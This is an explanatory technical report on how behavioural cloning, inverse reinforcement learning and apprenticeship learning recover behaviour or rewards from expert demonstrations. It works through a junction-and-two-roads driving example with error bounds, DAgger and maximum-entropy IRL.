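# How inverse reinforcement learning, behavioural cloning and apprenticeship learning are related as ways of recovering rewards from demonstrations

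## Demonstrations, decision processes and the three names

Behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning are three families of methods for learning from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the states an expert met and the actions the expert took. Behavioural cloning (BC) copies the expert's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions, under which those choices would make sense. Apprenticeship learning (AL), in the sense used here, seeks a way of acting that does about as well as the expert on a reward that the learner may never identify. Much of the work comes from robotics. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that people there can often demonstrate a task that they could not program.

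In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing down the reward can be the hard part, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) illustrated with driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A competent driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive but could not confidently state the weights. In practice, they wrote, people adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. People teach young adults to drive by demonstration instead.

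### The decision process

The shared language of the three families is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Take a driver at a junction, who turns left onto a coast road or right onto a motorway and then drives to the end. In the notation of Abbeel and Ng an MDP has six parts, and in this road example they are as follows:

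- S, the states: the junction, the coast road, the motorway and the end of the drive.
- A, the actions: left or right at the junction, and on either road the single action of driving on.
- T, the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Here they are all 0 or 1, since a left turn always leads to the coast road and a right turn always leads to the motorway.
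- D, the starting distribution: every drive begins at the junction.
- γ, the discount factor, which is 1.
- R, the reward, which the learner does not know.

The data are 100 demonstrations, in which the driver turns left 80 times and right 20 times. A drive along the coast is recorded as two state-action pairs, (junction, turn left) and (coast road, drive on), and then ends. The demonstrations contain 200 such pairs, but only the 100 at the junction involve a choice. They contain no rewards.

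The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. As a rule of thumb, γ corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at 0.99. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, use this correspondence to compare results for endless tasks with those for tasks of fixed length. Abbeel and Ng keep γ below 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), also allows γ = 1 and explains that, if rewards are bounded, smaller values keep the total finite when the task never ends. The drive in the road example ends after two actions, so it can use γ = 1, which adds the rewards without discounting.

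A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same total for an agent that first takes action a in state s, whatever π would have chosen, and then follows π. Q(junction, left) is the reward for turning left plus the reward for driving the coast road. The value of the junction is the average of its two Q-values, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An optimal policy gives positive probability only to actions with the highest Q-value.

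An optimal driver would therefore mix left and right turns only if the two Q-values were exactly equal. Real experts vary more than that, and many methods assume a rule under which better actions are more probable but not certain. Gammelli and colleagues use one such rule, the softmax policy, in a grid-world exercise. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), and as β grows the policy approaches one that always picks the best action. The temperature is 1/β. In the road example it is 1, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).

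One more definition does a great deal of work in comparisons between the families. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often, in expectation, the policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

which is the discounted number of visits to s times the probability of choosing a there. In the road data the average drive contains 0.8 visits to the pair (junction, left), 0.2 to (junction, right), 0.8 to (coast road, drive on) and 0.2 to (motorway, drive on). The entries add up to 2 because each drive contains two actions. Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 7*, of a reinforcement learning course at the Swiss institute EPFL, scales the measure by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. With γ = 1 that factor is zero, so the plain counts are the ones to use here.

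The expected total reward of a policy is then Σ ρ_π(s, a)R(s, a), the sum of each pair's reward times its visits. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward under every reward function, including the expert's. Policies and occupancy measures also correspond one to one, as Ho and Ermon recall from earlier work. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy, except in states the policy never reaches, where this divides zero by zero. Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, because the visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states, and those arrivals depend on the transition probabilities. On the coast road, for example, 0.8 visits must match 0.8 left turns.

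### What each family needs and what it returns

Removing the reward from the tuple leaves an MDP without a reward, (S, A, T, γ, D), which Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R. This is still the usual starting point, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) formulates the standard imitation learning setting in the same way. Ho and Ermon add that the learner cannot ask the expert for more data during training and receives no reward signal. Within these limits, the learner may know the transition probabilities, have only an environment or simulator in which to try actions, or have nothing beyond the recorded demonstrations.

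| Family | Data from the expert | What else the learner usually needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | States with actions | Nothing | A policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | States with actions | A transition model or access to the environment | A reward function |
| Apprenticeship learning | States, or features of states | Chosen features, a transition model or access to the environment, and an RL algorithm | One or more policies |

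Behavioural cloning requires the least of the three methods. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning. The recorded states are the inputs, the recorded actions are the labels, and training minimises the average discrepancy between the learner's actions and the expert's. This does not require the transition probabilities, and the resulting policy is ready for use. One exception is when a humanoid robot learns from motion capture of a person, because the recordings contain no motor commands for the robot to copy. Osa and colleagues cover a branch of cloning that uses a model of the dynamics for such problems.

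IRL usually needs more than behavioural cloning does because the learner has to test each candidate reward. In Gammelli and colleagues' general scheme, the algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward and finding the best policy for the current reward, and finding that policy takes either the transition probabilities or an environment to practise in. Osa and colleagues classified the literature up to 2018 and found that most IRL methods used a model and most cloning methods did not, although some newer IRL methods had also dropped the model. Cevher's overview lists IRL, without qualification, as requiring access to the environment.

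Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not always need the transition probabilities to estimate a reward. Piot and colleagues tested two algorithms that do without them. SCIRL (structured classification-based IRL) uses only the expert's data, and relative entropy IRL adds only some sample trajectories from a non-expert policy. But the reward must still be optimised to produce a policy, and to measure how well the learner would then act, Piot and colleagues ran a planning algorithm with full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

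Gammelli and colleagues compare the outputs of cloning and IRL using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. Cloning might produce an instruction to turn right at a particular intersection, while IRL might produce a score that favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. Such a score can also apply at intersections the expert never visited, which is the intuition behind the claim that a reward is the most transferable description of a task.

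The AL algorithm of Abbeel and Ng takes an MDP\R, a list of features, the expert's trajectories and an RL algorithm that can solve the MDP once it has a reward. Features are measurable properties of a state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. The trajectories need to record only states, not actions, because the method compares accumulated features rather than individual choices. Cevher's example is learning to drive from a video that shows how the car moved but not what the driver did. The algorithm returns a collection of policies, at least one of which performs nearly as well as the expert, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. It also computes reward weights, but these can differ from the expert's without affecting the performance guarantee.

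### One name, several meanings

Authors broadly agree on what behavioural cloning is, but they define IRL a little less consistently. Piot and colleagues use the term for learning a reward, which must then be optimised, whereas *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* also includes learning a policy from that reward. A report that IRL succeeded may therefore refer to the quality of the reward or the quality of the behaviour, and a poor reward can sometimes produce good behaviour.

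The term "apprenticeship learning" has no settled meaning. Abbeel and Ng used it for the whole task of learning from an expert, and gave "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as synonyms. In this sense, behavioural cloning is one approach to apprenticeship learning. It was the common approach in 2004, when they noted that most existing methods used supervised learning to mimic the demonstrator directly. Their own algorithm took a different approach that included an IRL step.

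Nine years later Piot and colleagues compared the two terms, using AL for learning a policy and IRL for learning a reward. Learning a policy can reduce to classification, with states as the inputs and actions as the classes, and the method that represented AL in their experiments was a pure classifier, which is the same thing as behavioural cloning. The distinction is blurred, though, because they also counted the 2004 algorithm as AL while describing it as inspired by IRL. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by the same three authors, contrasts IRL with "imitation learning" instead.

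Other authors reserve the name apprenticeship learning (AL) for methods that try to match the expert's results. Ho and Ermon define an AL algorithm as one that looks for a policy that performs better than the expert across a class of cost functions, a cost being a reward with the sign reversed. Gammelli and colleagues define AL as the matching of feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of chosen features along a policy's trajectories, and list it as one of three IRL methods, beside maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL. Osa and colleagues, whose survey has only two main classes, also put Abbeel and Ng's algorithm under IRL. Different papers therefore classify that algorithm as AL, as IRL, or as both. Newer surveys have not settled the terms either. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) draws its main line between explicit and implicit imitation and keeps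 IRL as a separate category.

From here on, this report uses "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstrations" as umbrella terms. Behavioural cloning means using supervised learning to learn a policy from the expert's state-action pairs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or likely; finding a policy for that reward is a separate step. Apprenticeship learning (AL) means finding a policy that performs about as well as the expert on an unknown reward. A perfect clone also performs as well as the expert, so these definitions classify methods by what they are designed to achieve. The classifier that Piot and colleagues labelled AL is therefore a cloning method, and their experiments compare cloning with IRL.

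## The case for copying the policy by behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem and solves it in three steps.

1. Collect the state-action pairs from the demonstrations.
2. Choose a policy class Π, the set of policies that the learner may return. This can be a table with one probability for each state and action, or a neural network with adjustable weights.
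3. Find the policy in Π that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s), where the sum runs over all recorded pairs.

This loss is also known as the log loss. A recorded action adds nothing to it if the policy was certain of that action, and adds an infinite amount if the policy ruled the action out. In the road example, let p be the probability of turning left. The 100 pairs on the open road involve no choice and add nothing. The junction gives

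L(p) = −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p).

The slope, −80/p + 20/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.8, so the clone turns left with probability 0.8. The loss there is 50.0, compared with 54.5 at p = 0.9 and 69.3 at p = 0.5.

Minimising the number of wrong predictions would give a different answer. A policy that turns left with probability p mispredicts 80(1 − p) + 20p turns on average, which is lowest at p = 1, so the best policy by that measure always turns left and never takes the motorway. The result also depends on the policy class. If the policy could output only a single steering angle and were trained to minimise squared error, the clone would steer towards a weighted average of left and right, which may take it into the field between the two roads.

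Behavioural cloning goes back to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained a small network to map camera and range-finder images to one of 45 steering directions. The first training set was 1,200 simulated road images labelled with the correct direction. The network then drove a van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. At forks, it could favour two very different directions at once and swing between them.

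By 1991 the training data came from a human driver instead of a simulator. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network while a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. The network could then drive on new stretches of the same kind of road at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

### Why copying may be enough

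ALVINN had no reward function, transition model or planner. Cloning is easy to scale because it fits one policy to a fixed dataset, with no planning loop inside the training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example answers, is behavioural cloning with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the actions.

The learner also doesn't have to know what the expert wanted. A clone that matches the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits also has the expert's occupancy measure, so it does as well as the expert on any reward. In the road example, the clone would do as well as the driver whether the driver likes the sea or dislikes lorries.

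### How small errors compound

The main objection to cloning is that one mistake can make another more likely. The demonstrations cover only states that the expert reached, and one bad steering decision can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the clone has no examples to follow. This is a case of covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model is given in training and those it is given in use. Pomerleau recognised early that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the demonstrations don't include examples of getting back there. His 1991 system therefore shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering label each time.

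Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from such errors can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. Suppose that each step has a loss between 0 and 1, that the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and that the clone chooses a different action with average probability ε in the states the expert meets. Over H steps, the probability that the clone ever leaves the expert's path is at most Hε. Leaving the path adds at most H to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

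Suppose a clone drives a car along a coast road beside a deep ditch. It makes H steering decisions, one at each step, and errs once in 10,000 decisions. If each error lost only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.01 steps on a 100-step road and 0.1 steps on a 1,000-step road. If any error puts the car in the ditch for the rest of the drive, the expected losses are about 0.5 and 48 steps, so making the road ten times as long increases the expected loss almost a hundredfold.

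The expected loss reaches the full H²ε when all the errors fall on the first step. At the same average error rate, the clone then has a 0.1 probability of failing at the start of a 1,000-step road and losing all 1,000 steps, so its expected loss is 100. No tighter bound is therefore possible from ε alone.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to help a cloned policy recover from its own errors. It starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then runs its own policy, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. If a car drifts towards a ditch, for example, the expert's label shows how to steer away from it. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains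 a new policy on the combined set, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

DAgger's guarantee replaces H²ε with roughly uHε, plus a constant. Here ε is an error rate on the states that the learners themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from the mistake in a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with the horizon H. If even the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again.

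Ross and colleagues tested this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back and its demonstrations never covered that position. DAgger improved less on cloning in handwriting recognition, where an earlier prediction affected later inputs only by supplying the previous letter. Cloning recognised 83.6 per cent of characters and DAgger 85.5 per cent.

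These gains require the expert to stay available and say what they would do in situations they did not get into. A half-trained policy also has to run in the environment, which could be dangerous on a real road.

### What log-loss cloning guarantees

For more than a decade the quadratic bound was a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then showed that cloning with the log loss can do much better, without asking the expert anything further. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that Π contains the expert's policy, and that the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, a clone trained on n demonstrations falls short of the expert by at most

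8B log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon does not appear. Take a task that ends in success or failure, so that B = 1, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05. The clone's success rate is then within 14 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The reason is easiest to see when every policy in Π is deterministic. Let q be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once on a complete expert trajectory. The candidate matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations has q below log(|Π|/δ)/n. Such a candidate departs from the expert's path with probability q and then loses at most B, so its expected loss is at most Bq.

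Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds. Their argument starts from the average error per step, ε, and uses the fact that q is at most Hε. Foster and colleagues instead bound the distance between the expert's trajectories and those of a clone trained on whole demonstrations. In the deterministic case, this distance comes down to q. In the example where every error falls on the first step, q equals Hε and both arguments give the same loss. But a learner that has seen enough complete trajectories is unlikely to learn such a policy.

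The horizon can return through either of the other terms. If each step carries a reward of up to 1, B grows to H. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, instead of sharing parameters between steps, log |Π| also grows in proportion to H. The bound for a fixed number of demonstrations then grows as follows:

| | Parameters shared between steps | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
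| Total reward at most 1 | No growth | H |
| Reward of up to 1 at each step | H | H² |

A transition model would help in the bottom right-hand case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an algorithm that uses known transition probabilities to improve on the best rate possible without them by at least a factor of √H, which is one measure of what cloning loses by not using a model. However, Foster and colleagues found that, without extra assumptions about the policy class, even a learner who can keep questioning the expert cannot improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case.

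Earlier guarantees for IRL were no better than those for cloning, although IRL uses information about the environment that cloning lacks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n and grew with H². They proved 1/n rates for a form of IRL whose rewards are linear in chosen features, measuring error by the distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectories.

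Cloning learns more slowly from an expert who doesn't always take the same action in the same situation. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises the known results, in which the general bound on lost reward shrinks as 1/√n for such experts, instead of 1/n for deterministic ones, where n is the number of demonstrations. If the driver in the road example turns left with a true probability of 0.8, an estimate of that probability from 100 drives has a standard error of 0.04, and halving the error takes 400 drives in total.

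### Where the guarantee stops

More demonstrations did not help in Super Tux Kart, which seems to conflict with the new theory. But that clone was a linear function of a tiny image, which probably could not reproduce a human's steering, and it output a continuous joystick position. Work since 2024 has shown that both features matter.

If the policy class Π does not contain the expert's policy, even unlimited data leave some error. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the error of log-loss cloning can exceed the smallest error achievable within Π by a factor of roughly the horizon times a logarithmic term. Methods that learn a reward and practise in the environment may have an advantage here. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) proves that some of these methods avoid compounding errors if the policy class meets a structural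 condition.

Continuous actions cause a different problem. The guarantee depends on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. Two steering angles that differ by a thousandth of a degree are different actions, so a clone that always stays close to the expert's angle still disagrees at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the clone's errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon. This happens even in stable systems, where small disturbances die away on their own, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the control that stabilises one destabilises the other. Applying no control would be safe in both but would not match the expert.

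The result also applies to IRL that uses only the demonstrations, so inferring a reward from them does not avoid the compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies can avoid it. In their simulations, action chunking, which commits to four or eight actions at a time, reduced the compounding. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* instead divides continuous actions into a finite set, which makes exact matches possible again but introduces some rounding error.

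A third difficulty is that the expert may make mistakes. Perhaps the driver always meant to take the coast road, and the 20 right turns were slips. The clone copies the slips too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how a learner can use noisy demonstrations to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. Once the error rate per step exceeds about 1/H, where H is the horizon, the number of recorded demonstrations needed grows exponentially with H, even if the learner knows how the noise works. Long error-free demonstrations are rare. With a 5 per cent error rate, about one 100-step demonstration in 170 is free of errors, and about one 200-step demonstration in 28,000.

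Querying the noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches, as DAgger does, reduces the requirement to a polynomial in the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues trained models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 using an expert that was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their interactive method clearly beat cloning. They offer this as one explanation for why language models often learn more when a teacher model scores their own attempts than when they copy its finished answers.

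None of these remedies gives cloning a reward function. In the road example, cloning returns only a 0.8 probability of turning left, and if a landslide closed the coast road, the clone would still turn left on four drives out of five. One can derive a reward from the policy, most simply by taking the logarithm of each action's probability, which gives −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. But these scores only restate how often the driver made each turn, and don't show whether the driver wanted the view, a quiet road or a shorter journey.

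## The case for inferring the reward by inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means looking for the reward that explains the driver's turns. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to an overview on the online forum LessWrong. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) offered three methods for solving it. They wanted to help machines learn skills from people who already have them, and to help scientists find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

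Ng and Russell argued in 2000 for learning a reward instead of a policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase in 2004 and added that the whole field of reinforcement learning is based on this assumption.

The claim about succinctness is plausible for driving. A policy for a whole city must specify an action for every junction and every destination, whereas a reward might need only a dozen weights for features such as speed and distance from the kerb. Abbeel and Ng also pointed to biomechanics, where simple rewards, usually built by hand, often account for complicated movements. One example is the minimum-jerk principle, under which primates move their limbs as smoothly as possible. But a reward is short partly because it leaves out much of what is needed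 to act, so the learner still needs a map and a planner to work out from the weights which way to turn at a particular junction.

The landslide changes the map, so what was learned has to transfer. A policy depends on both what the expert wants and how the expert's surroundings work, since turning left is only good if it leads to the coast road. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the score behind a policy already adds up future rewards using the old transition probabilities. A reward scores one step at a time, so a planner can combine it with a new map. This only works if the reward covers the new situation. After the landslide a left turn ends at a barrier, and no demonstration shows how much the driver would mind being stuck there. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats a learned reward as reusable by another agent with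 the same environment and goals, but only as a useful starting point if the new problem has some extra states.

### When a known policy is optimal

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case. The learner knows the expert's whole policy and all the transition probabilities, there are n states, and the reward depends only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is a₁. Let R be the list of the n rewards, and let P_a be the table whose row i gives the probabilities of each next state after action a in state i. The expert's values then satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, and solving for V gives

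V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve on it in any state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the next step. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so the current reward drops out of the comparison and only the value of the next state matters. The expert's action must lead to next states at least as good, on average, as those of any other action, which means P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV in every row. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

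(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a₁.

With k actions, this gives n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action. All are linear in R, so a computer can quickly check a candidate reward or search for one.

However, R = 0 always satisfies this condition. If the reward is zero in every state, the left side is zero, no action is better than any other and every policy is optimal. Any reward that is the same in all states satisfies the condition for the same reason. The condition rules out rewards that contradict the expert's behaviour, but many rewards remain, including some that don't explain that behaviour at all.

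### Choosing a reward with a linear programme

To pick one reward from those that remain, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The expert's action should beat the next best action by a wide margin, and the rewards should be small, with most of them zero. Write F_{ai} for row i of (P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹, so that F_{ai}R is the margin of the expert's action over action a in state i. The linear programme, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, is

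maximise Σᵢ min_{a ≠ a₁} F_{ai}R − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|,

subject to F_{ai}R ≥ 0 for all a and i, and |Rᵢ| ≤ R_max for all i.

The limit R_max is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every margin, so the maximum would be infinite without it. The penalty λ determines how much a non-zero reward lowers the objective.

In the road example, let c be the reward for driving the coast road and m the reward for driving the motorway, and set all other rewards to zero. Suppose the expert's policy is "always turn left". The only choice is at the junction, so the condition reduces to c − m ≥ 0. With road rewards between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the programme maximises c − m, which gives +1 for the coast and −1 for the motorway. The size of these numbers comes from the limit, not the driver, so a limit of 10 would have given +10 and −10. Adding the penalty doesn't help much, because any λ below 1 leaves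 the answer unchanged and any λ above 1 sets both rewards to zero.

This answer also doesn't account for the 20 right turns. If the programme had to treat both turns as optimal, it would need c = m, and the driver would have no preference. Assuming a perfectly optimal expert therefore rules out a driver who prefers one turn but sometimes takes the other. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

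When the number of states is small, the method takes little computation, since it needs only one matrix inversion and one linear programme, with no repeated planning. Estimating the transition probabilities from data can be far more demanding. Komanduru and Honorio studied a variant that finds the smallest reward for which every margin is at least 1. They proved that it returns a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, provided that the number of samples grows roughly as n² log(nk)/β² for n states and k actions. Here β is a margin that some reward, with absolute values adding up to 1, achieves in every state against every alternative action. As the best alternative action gets closer to the expert's, the largest possible β shrinks and the number of samples required grows without limit. The constants are also large. For ten states and two actions, with γ = 0.9, β = 1, a 10 per cent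 chance of reaching each state and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 4 billion samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real problem may need far fewer.

Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories, not the expert's full policy. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and keeps a list of policies, starting with a random one. It chooses weights under which the expert outperforms the policies on the list by as much as possible, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the original proposal as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Most later methods also alternate between adjusting a reward and planning with it.

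### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the assumption that the expert always acts optimally. They looked for a probability distribution over whole trajectories. It has to reproduce the expert's average feature totals, and many distributions do that, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The idea is to assume as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. If each action has a certain outcome, the answer has a simple form:

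P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward of the trajectory).

Two routes with the same total reward are equally likely, and a route worth one unit less is about 37 per cent as likely.

In the road example there are two possible trajectories, so the probability of taking the coast road is e^c/(e^c + e^m). Setting this to the observed 0.8 gives e^(c − m) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the coast road's reward must exceed the motorway's by ln 4, or about 1.386. The right turns now affect the inferred difference in reward. If the driver had turned left 90 times out of 100, the difference would have been ln 9, or about 2.197.

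An early application was close to this example. In an extended abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey described fitting the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Yellow Cab taxis in Pittsburgh. Features such as road type and number of lanes determined the reward for each stretch of road. The fitted model recommended routes that included some of the tricks cab drivers use to avoid traffic.

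The simple formula fails when outcomes depend on chance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The obvious extension of the formula multiplies exp(total reward) by the probability of the chance events. With no discounting, the sure path then has weight e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed shortcut almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that a third of agents take the shortcut and that practically all of them succeed, although half of them must fail. An IRL method built on this model would infer the wrong reward from the demonstrations of cautious experts.

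Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced the entropy of trajectories with causal entropy. This counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each given what the agent knows at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. Maximising it while matching the expert's features produces a soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Three equations define this policy:

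Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)],

V_soft(s) = log Σₐ exp Q_soft(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)),

where s′ is the next state. The first two are the soft Bellman equations. They have the same form as the equations of ordinary planning, except that the log of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. This soft maximum is always at least as large as the best Q-value, because it includes the bonus for keeping several actions in play. For a task of fixed length, a planner solves the equations backwards from the last step. In the shortcut example, the first equation averages the outcomes and values the shortcut at −49.5, so the predicted probability of taking it is practically zero.

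The coast road and the motorway each allow only one action, so V_soft(coast road) = c and V_soft(motorway) = m. At the junction, Q_soft is c for left and m for right, so the policy turns left with probability e^c/(e^c + e^m). The answer is again ln 4, because each action in this example has only one possible outcome.

### Fitting the reward

The learner can now choose the reward by maximum likelihood. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, r_θ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), and let π_θ be the soft-optimal policy for it. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is

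L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

For γ = 1 this is the log loss of behavioural cloning with the sign reversed, but here the policy has to come from planning with a reward. Gleave and Toyer show that, with enough data, most of the terms cancel. What remains is the expert's average total reward minus V_soft at the start, plus a constant. Raising the reward on the expert's trajectories increases the first term, while raising it anywhere that the learner's own policy goes increases the second. The gradient is therefore a difference between two sets of feature totals:

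∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_{π_θ}[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

If the expert spends more time on coast roads than the learner does, the weight for coast roads goes up. At the maximum, the expert and the learner spend the same amount of time on them.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current weights.
2. Follow the resulting policy forward through the transition probabilities to find its expected feature totals.
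3. Subtract these from the expert's totals.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference.

In the road example, one feature records a drive along the coast and the other a drive along the motorway. With both weights at 0, the learner expects 0.5 of each, while the expert's averages are 0.8 and 0.2. The differences are +0.3 for the coast and −0.3 for the motorway. With a step size of 1, these become the new weights, and the learner now turns left towards the coast with probability 0.65. The next two rounds raise this to 0.71 and 0.75. The weights eventually settle at 0.693 and −0.693, which are 1.386 apart. Starting from other weights can give a different pair that is also 1.386 apart.

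The method assumes that the expert is soft-optimal. This is a looser assumption than strict optimality, because every action has some probability and a few odd choices don't rule out an otherwise good reward. Gleave and Toyer describe it as modelling suboptimal actions as random mistakes. But the model also assumes that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. If the driver always wanted the coast road and took the wrong turn 20 times because of a confusing sign, the method would still infer a moderate preference of 1.386. This number also depends on the assumed temperature, and would be 2.77 at a temperature of 2 instead of 1.

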